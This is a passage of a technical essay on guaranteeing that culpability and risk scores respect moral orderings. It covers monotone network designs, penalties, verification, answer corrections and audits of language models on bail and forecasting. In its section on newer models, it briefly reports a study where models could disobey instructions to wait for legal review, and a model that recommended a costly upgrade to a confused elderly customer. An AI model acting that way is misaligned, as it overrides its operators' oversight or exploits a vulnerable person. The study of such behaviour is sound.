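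A surprising consequence is that a ReLU network with four layers of weights, none of them *positive*, is also a universal approximator. Each layer reverses the ordering, so an even number of layers restores it, and the reversals turn every other ReLU into its reflection. Sartor and colleagues then removed the restriction on weights altogether. Their layer separates the weight matrix W into its positive part W⁺ and its negative part W⁻ and computes

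W⁺σ(x) + W⁻σ(−x) + b,

where σ is the activation and b a constant. The first term multiplies a rising function by positive weights. The second multiplies a falling function by negative weights, so it rises too. Training can therefore move every weight freely, and the sign of the weight decides on which side the unit levels off. It remains an open question whether activations that never level off, such as the "leaky" version of ReLU, can be used in the same way.

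Sill's min-max network, published in 1998, uses no activation functions. It groups weighted sums with non-negative weights, takes the maximum within each group and then takes the minimum across the groups. Neither operation can lower the output when an input rises, so the result is monotone. The maxima produce the convex parts of the curve, and the minimum produces the parts that flatten. For instance, min(0.30 + 0.18 × harm, 0.66) reproduces the plateau from the reflected unit above, and one maximum is enough to express the rule that blame follows the greater of harm and intent. The network can approximate any continuous monotone function with finite slopes, and Daniels and Velikova adapted it to free inputs.

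A single weighted sum determines a min-max network's output for any given case, so training on that case adjusts only that sum. Runje and Shankaranarayana called such networks very difficult to train and said that nobody used them in practice. Smoother versions have since addressed the training problem. *Strategyproof Deep Reinforcement Learning for Online Resource Allocation* (2026) replaces the maximum and minimum with log-sum-exp, a smooth formula in which every weighted sum affects the output. *Monotone Optimisation with Learned Projections* (2026) instead uses averages of powers, which approach the true maximum and minimum as the power grows.

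Alavi, Zamani and Jafarpour (2026) built on the same idea in *Scalable Neural Safety Certification via Monotonicity*. Their max-monotone network computes the largest input and several maxima of non-negative weighted sums. It passes each of these values through a separate small rising network and takes the minimum of the results. Alavi and colleagues proved that this form can approximate any continuous monotone function with bounded slopes when all inputs lie between 0 and 1. They also used it to prove that physical systems, including a model of a power grid with 13,659 variables, stay out of unsafe states, so the design can handle many inputs. But it makes the output rise with every input, so it would have to be adapted for a culpability model with free inputs.

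### Curves and look-up tables

The curves of an additive model can consist of straight segments between fixed points, called knots. Such a curve never falls if each knot's value is at least as high as the one before, and the training procedure can enforce this short list of inequalities exactly. The curve for a free input has no such inequalities. The drawback of an additive model is that a given increase in harm must add the same amount at every level of intent. In the original table, going from harm 0 to harm 1 adds 0.05 for an accident and 0.19 for a purposeful act, which a sum of separate curves cannot reproduce.

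Stacking additive layers lifts this restriction. A Kolmogorov–Arnold network does this with a learned curve on every connection, where an ordinary network has a single weight. *Monotonic Kolmogorov-Arnold Networks* (Krasnov, Bertalanič and Fortuna, 2026) makes each curve a spline, a smooth curve controlled by a list of coefficients. The spline rises if its coefficients are in increasing order. The method guarantees this order by letting the first coefficient be any number and setting each later one to its predecessor plus e^ω, where training chooses ω for each step. For coefficients of 0.45, 0.64, 0.81 and 0.93, the three ω values are about −1.66, −1.77 and −2.12. Because e^ω is always positive, no value of ω gives a step of −0.08.

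MonoKAN, an earlier monotone network of this type, was guaranteed to be monotone only for some parameter values, so training had to push the parameters back into the permitted set. Krasnov and colleagues' network is guaranteed to be monotone for all parameter values. An auditor can also plot the curve on any connection. Since a rising spline can approximate a sigmoid, Daniels and Velikova's result also applies to networks with enough of these layers.

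Krasnov and colleagues also prove that monotone networks can describe cases about as well as unrestricted ones if they use at most twice as many numbers. Any smooth function is the sum of a rising and a falling part, so each number that goes up and down can be replaced by two that only rise, the rising part and the falling part with its sign reversed. Two cases that were close together under the old description can stay close under the new one. The theorem does not help with a culpability score, because the score is a single number, and subtracting one rising part from the other to recover the original function would bring back the violation of the ordering.

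A lattice is a look-up table that interpolates between its entries. The culpability example, with duress included, is a lattice with 32 entries. Inside a cell of the table, the slope in harm is a weighted average, with non-negative weights, of the differences between neighbouring entries along the harm axis. If each entry is at least as high as its neighbour with less harm, the interpolated score never falls as harm increases, anywhere in the grid. The converse also holds, so these inequalities permit every monotone lattice and exclude all others. The designer can leave an input unconstrained by omitting the inequalities along its axis.

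Rules about signs are often stricter than this. With harm and intent both measured from 0 to 1, consider

score = 0.05 + 0.5 × harm + 0.5 × intent − 0.3 × harm × intent.

A rule that forbids negative coefficients would reject this formula. But its values at the four corners are 0.05, 0.55, 0.55 and 0.75, which are in order, so the score never falls. The negative term means only that harm adds less when intent is already high.

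A lattice also makes it easy to see what a constraint does to bad labels. Suppose the labelled verdicts for reckless people average 0.66 at harm 2 and 0.58 at harm 3, with equally many cases of each. The ordered table with the smallest squared error then has 0.62 in both places. The constraint turns the reversal into a tie, but it cannot recover how much higher the score for the graver harm should be.

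*Regularization Strategies for Quantile Regression* (2021) notes that a lattice with enough knots can approximate any continuous function on a bounded range. If the function is monotone, its values at the knots already satisfy the inequalities, so imposing them does not prevent the approximation. But adding knots can make the lattice very large. Two knots per input require 2ᴰ entries for D inputs, or 65,536 for 16 inputs, and four knots per input would require more than 4 billion. Gupta and colleagues therefore first pass each input through its own rising curve, called a calibrator, and then use only two knots per input. They trained lattices with up to 16 inputs this way.

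Deep lattice networks stack calibrators, weighted sums and small lattices. According to *Multi-Horizon Time Series Forecasting of non-parametric CDFs with Deep Lattice Networks* (2025), their weighted sums use one matrix with no negative weights for the constrained inputs and an unrestricted one for the others. In 2023 Runje and Shankaranarayana called these networks the most widely used monotone method, but criticised them for being rigid and needing very many parameters.

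A lattice only accepts inputs within the range of its grid, so the model first replaces any value outside that range with the nearest limit. If the grid for the number of victims ends at 30, then 31 victims and 3,000 get the same score, which satisfies the ordering only because ties are allowed.

### Working on the slope directly

Wehenkel and Louppe (2019), in *Unconstrained Monotonic Neural Networks*, let an ordinary network represent the slope of the score and force only its output to be positive. The score is then the area under the slope:

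score = β(x) + ∫ g(t, x) dt, with t running from 0 to the level of harm

Here x stands for all the other inputs, β(x) is the score at harm 0, and g(t, x) is the rate at which blame rises with harm at harm level t. If β were 0.45 and g were 0.19 up to harm 1, 0.17 from there to harm 2 and 0.12 from there to harm 3, adding the area under g to β would give the scores for purposeful harm. Statisticians had earlier integrated exponentials to keep splines rising in the same way.

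A network can approximate any continuous positive slope, so this method can approximate any continuously differentiable increasing function of one variable. The other inputs may affect both g and β in any way. In *Unconstrained Monotonic Calibration of Predictions in Deep Ranking Systems* (2025), for example, the features of each item change how a recommender system corrects its first prediction, but for fixed features a higher first prediction always leads to a higher corrected one.

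A weakness of this construction in the culpability example is that it guarantees the ordering only for harm. Making g and β rise with intent would guarantee the ordering for intent too, but then harm could never matter less for a purposeful act than for an accidental one. The guarantee is also only as exact as the computer's estimate of the area, which is based on a limited number of points and needs more of them when the slope is more jagged.

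Nolte, Kitouni and Williams (2023) handle several orderings at once in *Expressive Monotonic Neural Networks*. They begin with a network g whose slope in every input stays between −λ and λ, a limit known as a Lipschitz bound. Then they add λ times each constrained input:

f(x) = g(x) + λ × (sum of the constrained inputs)

The slope of f in each constrained input lies between 0 and 2λ, so f never falls as that input rises. The steepest step in the original culpability table is 0.35, from recklessness to purpose at harm 3, so a model needs a λ of at least 0.175 to match it. Free inputs go into g but not into the added sum. The bound limits their slopes too, so a small change in any input can change the score only a little.

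Nolte and colleagues limit the slope of g in each input separately. If they limited its overall steepness instead, g could not have slope −λ in both harm and intent at once. The finished score could then never be flat in both at the same time, even though the moral orderings allow such a plateau.

Nolte and colleagues enforce the bound by scaling down the weights of each layer. ReLU wastes part of the permitted slope, so they use an activation that sorts small groups of values instead. With one way of scaling the weights, the network can provably approximate every monotone function within the slope limit, and raising λ relaxes the limit. There is no such proof for the scaling that trained best, although a deep enough network could fit every function they tried. Physicists at CERN use the design to select particle collisions in real time. The design also allows complex free inputs. In a test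 on chest X-rays, the model combined the output of an image-recognition network with four items of patient data, two of which had a required direction.

### Trees with ordered leaves

A decision tree applies a series of tests to a case, such as whether harm is 2 or more, until the case reaches an endpoint, or leaf, with a score. In a tree with a single test on harm, the leaf for more harm must not have the lower score. Gupta and colleagues note that verifying a larger tree means checking all pairs of leaves. Checking each test separately can miss violations. Suppose a tree first separates harm 0–1 from harm 2–3, with average scores of 0.4 and 0.5. It then splits only the low-harm side by intent and gives purposeful acts there a score of 0.6. A purposeful act now scores 0.6 at harm 1 but 0.5 at harm 2.

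A simple safeguard is to choose a value between the two sides, such as 0.45, and keep every later leaf on the low-harm side at or below it and every leaf on the high-harm side at or above it. This is stricter than the ordering requires, because within that tree it also stops purposeful harm of degree 1 from outscoring accidental harm of degree 2, which the ordering does not rank against each other. Comparing only the pairs of leaves that the ordering ranks avoids this problem, and a large enough tree can then approximate any continuous monotone function in small steps.

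Boosted trees, which add up the outputs of many small trees, keep the guarantee because a sum of rising functions is rising. Tan describes them as an increasingly standard part of credit scoring. Lenders often feed them summaries of a borrower's history, such as an average, a maximum or a count of breaches. Each summary rises with every entry in the history, so the score is monotone in the raw history. The result still depends on every step, so if another program turned a police report into a harm level, monotone trees could not correct its mistakes.

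Tree scores also change in jumps and stay constant beyond the range of the training data, so the most extreme cases tie. When Nolte and colleagues compared methods on simulated particle data, monotone trees preserved the ordering but produced a jagged boundary between accepted and rejected events.

### Guaranteeing that a felony counts for more

None of these constructions alone guarantees the pairwise ordering of felonies over misdemeanours, but changing the inputs secures the strong form of that ordering with any monotone model. The model receives the number of felonies and the *total* number of convictions, and its score must not fall when either increases. Replacing a misdemeanour with a felony raises the number of felonies and leaves the total unchanged, so the score cannot fall. Adding a misdemeanour raises only the total, so it cannot lower the score either.

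The strong form may be too strict, however. In Chen and Zhang's simulation, a fourth felony adds 0.089 to the outcome, while a first misdemeanour adds log(11/10), or 0.095, so a model with the strong guarantee could not represent the true relationship. The weak form, which compares the two only when a person has equally many of each, holds in the simulation. A look-up table with an entry for every combination of counts can impose it exactly, with one inequality for each pair of equal counts.

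Gupta, Louidor and colleagues (2020) discuss the same difficulty in *Multidimensional Shape Constraints*. In an additive model, the strong form requires the felony curve to be steeper at its flattest point than the misdemeanour curve is at its steepest, which rules out even a pair of simple logarithmic curves. They propose a looser constraint called range dominance, which requires that going from the lowest to the highest number of felonies change the score at least as much as doing the same for misdemeanours. Because this constrains only the total change across each range, it does not ensure that any particular felony counts for more than a misdemeanour.

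### The constructions compared

In the third column, "yes" means that a large enough model can approximate any continuous monotone function on a bounded range as closely as one likes.

| Construction | Where the guarantee holds | Universal approximator? | How free inputs enter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-negative weights, ReLU | Everywhere | No, convex functions only, and not all of those | First-layer weights of either sign |
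| Non-negative weights, sigmoid | Everywhere | Yes | First-layer weights of either sign |
| Mixed or alternating activations | Everywhere | Yes | First-layer weights of either sign, or through an ordinary network |
| Min-max network | Everywhere | Yes | Weights of either sign |
| Max-monotone network | Everywhere | Yes, for bounded slopes and inputs from 0 to 1 | Not part of the design |
| Additive curves | Everywhere | No, inputs cannot interact | Curves without inequalities |
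| Monotone Kolmogorov–Arnold network | Everywhere | Yes, with enough layers | Through an ordinary network |
| Lattice | Everywhere, but flat beyond the grid | Yes | No inequalities along their axes |
| Integral of a positive slope | Everywhere for one input, up to numerical error | Yes, for smooth functions of that input | Through the slope and the starting value |
| Lipschitz bound plus linear term | Everywhere | Yes, as λ grows, with the proven scaling | Left out of the linear term |
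| Trees with ordered leaves | Everywhere, but flat beyond the data | Yes, in steps, if only ranked leaves are compared | Unrestricted questions |

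## Can a training penalty followed by a proof do the same job?

Each construction above fixes the model's form before training. Engineers can instead train an ordinary network with a penalty for breaking the ordering, then try to prove that no violations remain. The penalty alone does not guarantee that the network follows the ordering. The proof is practical for small networks and many tree ensembles, but often not for larger networks.

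### The penalty

The penalty is a second term in the training loss:

total loss = prediction loss + λ × average of max(0, −slope)²

The slope is the rate at which the score rises with a constrained input, and λ is the weight of the penalty. Each point where the score falls as the input rises adds the square of the slope to the penalty, and other points add nothing. For an input that should lower the score, such as duress, the formula reverses the sign of the slope.

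*Certified Monotonic Neural Networks* (Liu, Han and colleagues, 2020) averages its penalty over 1,024 points drawn afresh from the whole input range at every training step. The penalty squares the slope for each constrained input separately, then adds the results. An earlier penalty, in *How to Incorporate Monotonicity in Deep Networks While Preserving Flexibility?* (2019), added the slopes first, so a steep rise in the output as harm increased could cancel out a fall as intent increased.

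In the culpability example, suppose that straight lines join the four scores for reckless people. The slope is −0.08 between harm 2 and harm 3 and positive elsewhere, so points spread evenly over the range give an average penalty of about 0.002. With λ = 1, this may add less to the loss than fitting the data slightly worse would. With λ = 100, the penalty is about 0.2, which is much more likely to outweigh the worse fit. But because the penalty squares the slope, halving the fall removes three quarters of the penalty, so the penalty does less to correct the violation as it shrinks. Liu and colleagues found that the smallest slope always ended slightly below zero until they added a small constant to the formula.

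A penalty can also compare pairs of cases, as long as the two cases differ only in the constrained input. Random pairs don't work because they can differ in other inputs too. In the example, an accident with harm 3 scores 0.25 and a purposeful act with harm 1 scores 0.64. This isn't a violation, since intent also differs, but a penalty on random pairs would count it as one and push the model to ignore intent. Alif and Afrin (2026) tried a random-pair penalty as a cautionary example in *Monotonicity Under Federated Aggregation*, and it either had little effect or made the predictions worse.

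For the pairwise ordering of felonies (u) over misdemeanours (v), the penalised quantity is the gap between two slopes:

max(0, slope in v − slope in u)²

The strong form applies this condition everywhere, and the weak form applies it only where the two counts are equal. In an additive model, applying it at equal counts is enough for the weak form, because each curve depends on one count. If the counts interact, doing so controls only very small increases.

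Chen and Ye combine three penalties, for individual, weak pairwise and strong pairwise monotonicity, in a simple loop:

1. Train the model with all three weights at zero.
2. Compute each penalty on an evenly spaced grid of inputs.
3. Raise the weight of every penalty that is above zero, retrain, and repeat until all of them vanish.

The loop removes only the violations that its penalties cover. On a set of credit records, Chen and Ye's model with individual and weak penalties gave a risk value of 3.9 to a borrower with one payment 30–59 days late, one 60–89 days late and one at least 90 days late. If the first payment was a month later still, the value dropped to 3.4. With the strong penalty, the values were 3.1 and 3.2, so the extra month no longer lowered the risk value.

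### Why a zero penalty is not a proof

A penalty measures slopes at the points it checks and is blind to the rest. Suppose a network scored reckless people by this formula:

score = 0.60 − 0.05 × harm + 0.05 × sin(2π × harm)

The slope is about 0.26 at harm 0, 1, 2 and 3, so a penalty computed at those four levels is zero. But the scores there are 0.60, 0.55, 0.50 and 0.45, so the score falls with each step up in harm. Training is unlikely to produce a curve this extreme, but the penalty can miss smaller dips between points in the same way.

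A finer grid helps when each curve has only one input. Chen and Ye (2022), in *Monotonic Neural Additive Models*, used such a grid instead of certification, provided the curves were smooth enough. To make that condition exact, suppose the slope changes by at most K per unit of harm and the grid points are s apart. Every point in the range is then within s/2 of a grid point, so a slope of at least K × s/2 at every grid point proves that the curve never falls as harm increases. If K is unknown, no finite grid can prove this.

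Grids become impractical when inputs interact, since four inputs with 100 values each already give 100 million points. Chen and Ye's later model, in which some counts interact, has no such proof.

Random points scale better but still miss some violations. Alif and Afrin trained models in 1,320 runs on six tasks, in a setting where hospitals or states cannot pool their records. Unconstrained models broke the required orderings on between 7% and 87% of the input range. In all 30 settings compared, adding random points from the whole range to the penalty left fewer violations across that range than penalising the training cases alone, though some remained. The benefit came from the points' location rather than their number. Liu and colleagues warn that random sampling can fail when there are many inputs. For a data set with 276 inputs, they first had the network condense the unconstrained ones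 into 10.

### A separate weight for every case

Gupta, Marla and colleagues (2021), in *PenDer*, attack the fading pressure of the squared penalty. For each training case i, their loss adds

μ × max(0, −slope)² + λᵢ × max(0, −slope).

After each round of training, λᵢ grows by μ times the remaining fall at case i. If a case keeps violating the ordering, the penalty for a fall of a given size therefore keeps growing, and the second term still pushes the fall towards zero even when it is tiny. This is the augmented Lagrangian method, a standard way to solve constrained optimisation problems.

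One test of PenDer used law school applications, with 128,000 in the training set, and required that the predicted chance of admission never fall as the LSAT score rose. An ordinary network met this requirement for 44% of the test applicants. PenDer met it for all of them, with an accuracy of 74.9% compared with the ordinary network's 75.2%. A lattice matched PenDer on both measures, but its predictions did not change with the LSAT score at all. PenDer's predictions had an average slope of 0.07 with respect to the score, half that of the ordinary network.

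Gupta and colleagues take this as a reason to prefer penalties, since a flat curve satisfies the ordering but gives no credit for a better score. But a penalty permits flat curves too. On an airline's sales data, PenDer's average slope with respect to price was 0.010, compared with 0.061 for the ordinary network. The perfect result for law school applicants is not a proof, because each applicant was tested only at a fixed list of LSAT scores.

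### Proving that no violation remains

Liu and colleagues supply the missing proof for networks with ReLU units. The method relies on the fact that such a network consists of flat pieces joined at edges, so its slope takes only finitely many values. The following small network reproduces the original scores for reckless people exactly:

score = 0.30 + 0.17 × ReLU(harm) + 0.02 × ReLU(harm − 1) − 0.27 × ReLU(harm − 2)

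A unit is on when the number inside its brackets is positive. The slope in harm is the sum of the weights of the units that are on, and the proof is a search for the smallest sum:

1. Give each unit a variable that is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off.
2. Add linear inequalities that allow only those combinations of 0s and 1s that some real input produces.
3. Ask a solver for the combination with the smallest slope.
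4. If that slope is zero or more, the ordering holds over the whole range. If it is negative, multiply λ by 10, retrain and start again.

Three units can be on or off in eight combinations. The smallest sum, −0.27, would require the third unit to be on alone, which is impossible because any harm above 2 turns on the other two as well. The smallest possible slope is 0.17 + 0.02 − 0.27 = −0.08, so the network fails the check. If retraining changes the last weight from −0.27 to −0.15, the smallest slope becomes 0.04, the scores are 0.30, 0.47, 0.66 and 0.70, and the network passes.

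The repaired network still has a negative weight, which a design with non-negative weights would forbid. The method's main attraction is that it allows such weights, and training makes use of them. In one of Liu and colleagues' certified networks, the product of weights was negative along 42,972 of the 100,000 paths from a constrained input to the output.

Problems that mix yes-or-no variables with linear inequalities are called mixed-integer linear programs. Commercial solvers split them into cases and discard those that can't contain the best solution. A solver can stop before finishing if it shows that the smallest slope is at least zero, because the exact value no longer matters.

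The check took less than four seconds on a 48-core machine when the first layer had 100 units. Depth is a much greater obstacle than width, because the slope in a deeper network depends on products of on–off variables, and the direct method needs a new variable for every path through the units. Three hidden layers of 20 units each have 8,000 such paths, and Liu and colleagues did not expect the solvers of the time to finish the check within an hour.

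The method cuts a deep network into blocks of two layers and certifies each block separately. If every block is increasing, so is the network. But two decreasing blocks also make an increasing network, so the method can reject a network that obeys the ordering. To avoid this, the method penalises violations in every block during training. This brings back some of the restriction that certification was meant to remove, though a two-layer block still has far more freedom than a single layer with non-negative weights.

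### What current verifiers can handle

No known method can quickly verify monotonicity for every network. *Checking extracted rules in Neural Networks* (2025) shows that verifying a monotonicity rule is co-NP-complete for networks with yes-or-no inputs. Anyone can quickly confirm a violation given the pair of cases, but in the worst case, ruling out all violations may take time that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

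*Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems* (2026) proves that checking monotonicity is exactly as hard as certifying robustness, that is, proving that small changes to an input cannot change the label. Because the two problems are equivalent, the powerful solvers developed for robustness can also check orderings. For networks with sigmoid units, checking belongs to a harder complexity class, so tools either cannot guarantee an answer or must replace the sigmoid curve with an approximation.

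*Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how leading verifiers work. They compute bounds on the values each unit can take over a region of inputs. If the bounds are too loose to show whether the property holds, the verifier splits the region in two, or treats a unit's on and off states as separate cases, and computes tighter bounds for each part. It stops when it has proved the property for every part or found a counterexample. *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) names α,β-CROWN as the state of the art among these tools and reports that the size of network they can handle has recently grown rapidly.

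Those gains carry over only partly, because a robustness proof usually covers a small neighbourhood of one input, while an ordering has to hold everywhere. In experiments published in November 2026, Alif and Afrin could certify only the networks built to be monotone. For their best penalty-trained networks, they could say with 95% confidence that violations covered less than 0.2% of the input range. They add that tighter bounds would extend the reach of exact proofs.

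Tree ensembles are easier to verify because their output is a sum. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026) examines models that predict whether an earthquake will make the ground slide sideways. The required ordering is that stronger shaking must never lower the predicted risk. Comparing two copies of the whole model took 480 seconds, while checking each of the 100 trees separately took less than a second per tree. Since every tree satisfied the ordering, so did their sum. If a fall in one tree is offset by a rise in another, the separate checks can't show whether the sum satisfies the ordering, and only the slower comparison can.

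In 2020, *Verifying Tree Ensembles by Reasoning about Potential Instances* described a similar check for models of at most 50 trees. The check divides the input range whenever the solver runs out of time. When an ensemble is too large for an exact answer, Devos, Meert and Davis (2020), in *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles*, compute upper and lower bounds that improve the longer the program runs. A lower bound of zero on the change in score would prove that the model follows a moral ordering.

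### Retraining on counterexamples

A failed check at least produces an example of the failure. *Counterexample-Guided Learning of Monotonic Neural Networks* (Sivaraman, Millstein and colleagues, 2020) uses such examples as extra training data. For each training case, a solver looks for the cases that violate the ordering most severely when paired with it. These invented cases have no labels, so the method supplies them. In classification, each invented case gets the label of the real one. When the output is a number, the real case and the invented ones all get the average of their predictions.

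On average, this removed 62% of the counterexamples found for test cases, but results varied widely. For a model of income, the counterexamples for hours worked fell from 84 to none. For a model of heart disease with two constrained inputs, they fell only from about 60 to 40. Removing more counterexamples can also make predictions worse. On two data sets, the networks with the fewest counterexamples predicted worse after correction than the original networks did.

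### Correcting the answers instead of the model

To obtain a guarantee, Sivaraman and colleagues leave the violations in the network and correct its answers. The *upper envelope* replaces a case's score with the highest score of any case that is no graver and otherwise identical. The *lower envelope* uses the lowest score of any case that is at least as grave. For reckless people without duress, looking only at harm, the results are:

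| | Harm 0 | Harm 1 | Harm 2 | Harm 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original score | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| Upper envelope | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.66 | 0.66 |
| Lower envelope | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.58 |
| Average of the two | 0.30 | 0.47 | 0.62 | 0.62 |

At harm 3, the upper envelope is the network's highest output from harm 0 to 3, which is 0.66, at harm 2. At harm 2, the lower envelope is the lowest output at harm 2 or 3, which is 0.58. For any network, the upper envelope can never fall as harm rises, because the maximum at each level of harm includes every case from the level below.

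Both envelopes turn the reversal into a tie, the upper by raising the score of the person who did more harm and the lower by reducing the score of the person who did less. Sivaraman and colleagues choose whichever fits the training data better. A court might prefer the lower envelope regardless of fit, on the principle that a defect in the model should not count against a defendant. With the upper envelope, one absurdly high score for a trivial harm would also become the minimum for every graver case.

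With several orderings, the search has to cover all the constrained inputs jointly. Suppose accidents score 0.5 at harm 0 and 0.3 at harm 1, while negligent acts score 0.3 and 0.2. A search that varies one input at a time raises the accident at harm 1 to 0.5 but the negligent act at harm 1 only to 0.3, because it never reaches the accident at harm 0. The negligent act still scores lower than the accident at harm 1, which violates the ordering. A joint search raises both to 0.5.

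An envelope takes much less computation than a proof about the whole model because one of the two cases being compared is already known. Sivaraman and colleagues ran both searches on a network with three layers of 12 units that predicted cars' fuel consumption. Finding the worst violating pair for one input took 48 minutes, while correcting a prediction with an envelope added only a few seconds. That delay recurs with every prediction and grows with the size of the network.

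Isotonic regression, an older repair, finds the ordered scores closest to the original ones, usually by squared error, by pooling neighbours that are out of order. If 90 reckless people did harm 2 and 10 did harm 3, their scores of 0.66 and 0.58 would both become 0.9 × 0.66 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.652. Unlike an envelope, this method gives more weight to scores based on more cases.

The same idea works for a whole model if engineers can list every possible case. For the 32 cases of the culpability example, a solver can find the nearest table that satisfies all 64 comparisons between neighbours. This step, called a projection, turns the model into a monotone look-up table. With many inputs, however, few people in the data differ only in harm and intent. Isotonic regression then has almost no pairs to compare, which is why Sivaraman and colleagues consider it ineffective in high dimensions.

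Isotonic regression is also commonly used to convert a classifier's scores into probabilities, as Tan mentions. This does not repair an ordering, because it passes every score through the same non-decreasing curve. A person wrongly scored above someone else before the conversion still scores at least as high as the other person afterwards.

### When the route is worth taking

The case for this route is strongest when the model already exists. A court that has bought a scoring network could put an envelope around it without retraining it. The court would need the network's weights to run the solver, unless the inputs took so few values that it could query every relevant case.

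Penalties also suit orderings that are hard to build in. PenDer, for instance, required the predicted price of a used car to fall with mileage and to fall more slowly as mileage grew. Penalties may also suit weak pairwise monotonicity, because few designs other than look-up tables can impose it without also imposing the strong form. Proofs are less adaptable, but proving the strong form needs only a small change to Liu and colleagues' program. In a two-layer ReLU network, the gap between the slopes for felonies and misdemeanours is a sum over the units that are on, just as each slope is, so the solver can minimise that gap instead.

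For a new model with ordinary orderings on a short list of inputs, building the constraints in is usually better than training with a penalty and then proving that the orderings hold. Alif and Afrin's networks with built-in constraints were as accurate as unconstrained ones, and their guarantee required no search. A built-in guarantee also lasts longer. Tan argues that a guarantee must hold through retraining, fine-tuning and dropout, which switches off random units to estimate how uncertain a prediction is. A certificate covers one fixed set of weights, so any of these can invalidate it.

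Even averaging the weights of two certified models can break the ordering. Alif and Afrin give the example of ReLU(2x) and −3 × ReLU(2 − x), neither of which falls as x rises. Averaging their weights, as hospitals might do to share a model without sharing records, gives −ReLU(x/2 + 1), which falls as x rises above −2. Two networks with non-negative weights do not have this problem, because the averages of their weights are also non-negative.

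## How much can testing a finished model show?

Certifying a network requires its weights, and building an ordering in requires control over the model's design. An audit requires neither. The auditor puts cases to the finished model and reads its answers, in four steps:

1. Take a case, such as a reckless person who did harm of degree 2 without duress.
2. Copy it and change only the ordered input, here by raising the harm to degree 3.
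3. Put both cases to the model.
4. Record a violation if the graver case gets the lower score.

Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. Testers often cannot find out what the correct output would be, which is known as the "oracle problem", and *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) presents metamorphic testing as a way around it. An auditor doesn't need to know how much blame a reckless person deserves, only that the second score should not be lower than the first. Because the cases need no labels, large audits are practical. The tool in *LLMORPH* (2026) tests language models through an online interface using unlabelled texts. For *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing*, Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2025) ran about 560,000 tests on three models.

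The auditor has to decide how large a reversal must be before it counts. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (2024) deals with models that estimate probabilities. If one event implies another, the first must not get the higher probability. When it does, the check divides the gap between the two probabilities, p and q, by

√(p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) + β),

where β is a constant, and lets small results pass as near-ties. If β is negligible, a reversal from 0.66 to 0.58 counts as 0.12, while one from 0.09 to 0.01 counts as 0.26. This suits forecasts, because the difference between 1% and 9% matters more than the difference between 58% and 66%. It suits a court less well. If the court treats everyone above 0.6 as culpable, the reversal from 0.66 to 0.58 changes the label.

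Language models add another difficulty, since they can answer the same question differently each time. Suppose a model has the same 10% chance of granting bail to each of two suspects. If it is asked about each suspect once, there is a 9% chance that it will release the one with the worse record and refuse the other. Averaging many answers removes these reversals from the audit, but not from the court's decisions if the court asks only once.

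### The bail test

Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, audited bail decisions by GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model now several generations old. They took the COMPAS records of 1,560 suspects and made ten altered versions of each, five with a worse criminal record and five with a better one. Each version changed one or two of four inputs: the seriousness of the charge and the numbers of prior crimes, juvenile misdemeanour charges and juvenile felony charges. The suspect's age and sex stayed the same.

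For 78 suspects, or 5%, at least one alteration moved the decision the wrong way. Most of these moves were to or from "undecided", an answer the model sometimes gave although the prompt demanded yes or no. In three cases a worse record turned a refusal into an approval, and in seven a better record turned an approval into a refusal. These outright reversals affected about 0.6% of suspects. These results come from the setting that makes the model's answers most predictable. With more randomness, the number of suspects with a wrong-way move fell from 78 to 21, and outright reversals fell from ten to two.

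Fluri and colleagues suggest that the rate was low because the model saw only a few inputs and could apply a simple rule to them. The same model did much worse on forecasts that should move in one direction over time, such as the men's 100-metre record in 2025, 2028 and later years. It strongly violated the ordering in 42% of these series, and the more capable GPT-4 did so in 16%.

### Tests of newer models

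*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, 2026) tested nine newer language models in three imaginary jobs, raising the stakes in five steps. In one job, the model monitored a factory under instructions to wait for legal review, but it could disobey them to stop a chemical leak. The threatened damage grew from a contained breach to the poisoning of a wildlife reserve and a nearby school. Each model answered 500 times at every step, 100 times for each of five wordings.

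Libert and colleagues then divided the net change in how often a model acted by the total movement, with a correction for noise. A rate that rises from 20% to 80% and then falls to 60% has moved 80 points for a net change of 40, so it scores about 0.5. A rate that never reverses scores 1. Only five of the 27 combinations of model and job scored below 0.9, and no model reversed in the case of the leak. In another job, the model could recommend an upgrade to a confused elderly customer. GPT-5.4 recommended it less often as the price rose, but more often again at the last step, when the upgrade cost half the customer's monthly pension.

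This score is too lenient for auditing a moral ordering. It accepts movement in either direction, so a model that treated worse leaks as less serious would also score 1. It also averages over the five wordings, and a change of wording alone moved the rate of one action by up to 99 percentage points. A model could therefore treat a more serious case in one wording less severely than a milder case in another, even when its averages were in the right order.

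In *OptimismBench*, Cho and Koshiyama (2026) found many more reversals in probability estimates. They tested five models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on series of cases in which the evidence pointed more and more strongly in one direction. In English, the models' estimates moved the wrong way in 28% to 33% of comparisons. But the same models broke a simpler rule, that two events together cannot be likelier than one of them alone, in at most 10% of tests. Cho and Koshiyama think training corrects single-step errors more easily than inconsistencies across a series.

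Neither study repeats the bail test, and Cho and Koshiyama's orderings are predictive, not moral, so neither study gives a figure directly comparable to the 5%. The 2026 results do show that reversals still occur in models newer than GPT-3.5-turbo. They also suggest that the rate depends heavily on the task, so a court can learn little from an audit of a model's bail decisions about how the same model would judge other matters, such as parole.

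### What a clean audit proves

Suppose an auditor draws n pairs at random and finds no violation. If the true share of violations is p, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest p that would still produce a clean result 5% of the time is the upper limit at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n.

For 1,560 pairs without a violation, the limit is 0.19%. If the model then makes ten million decisions, and someone compares each with an altered case chosen in the same way, about 19,000 of those comparisons could still be violations. Reducing the limit to one in a million would take about three million pairs without a violation.

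Testing several altered versions of each suspect provides less evidence than testing the same number of different suspects. Fluri and colleagues' 1,560 suspects gave 15,600 comparisons, but the ten comparisons for each suspect are not independent, because a model that handles one version sensibly will probably handle the others sensibly too. The limit of 0.19% therefore counts each suspect as one observation.

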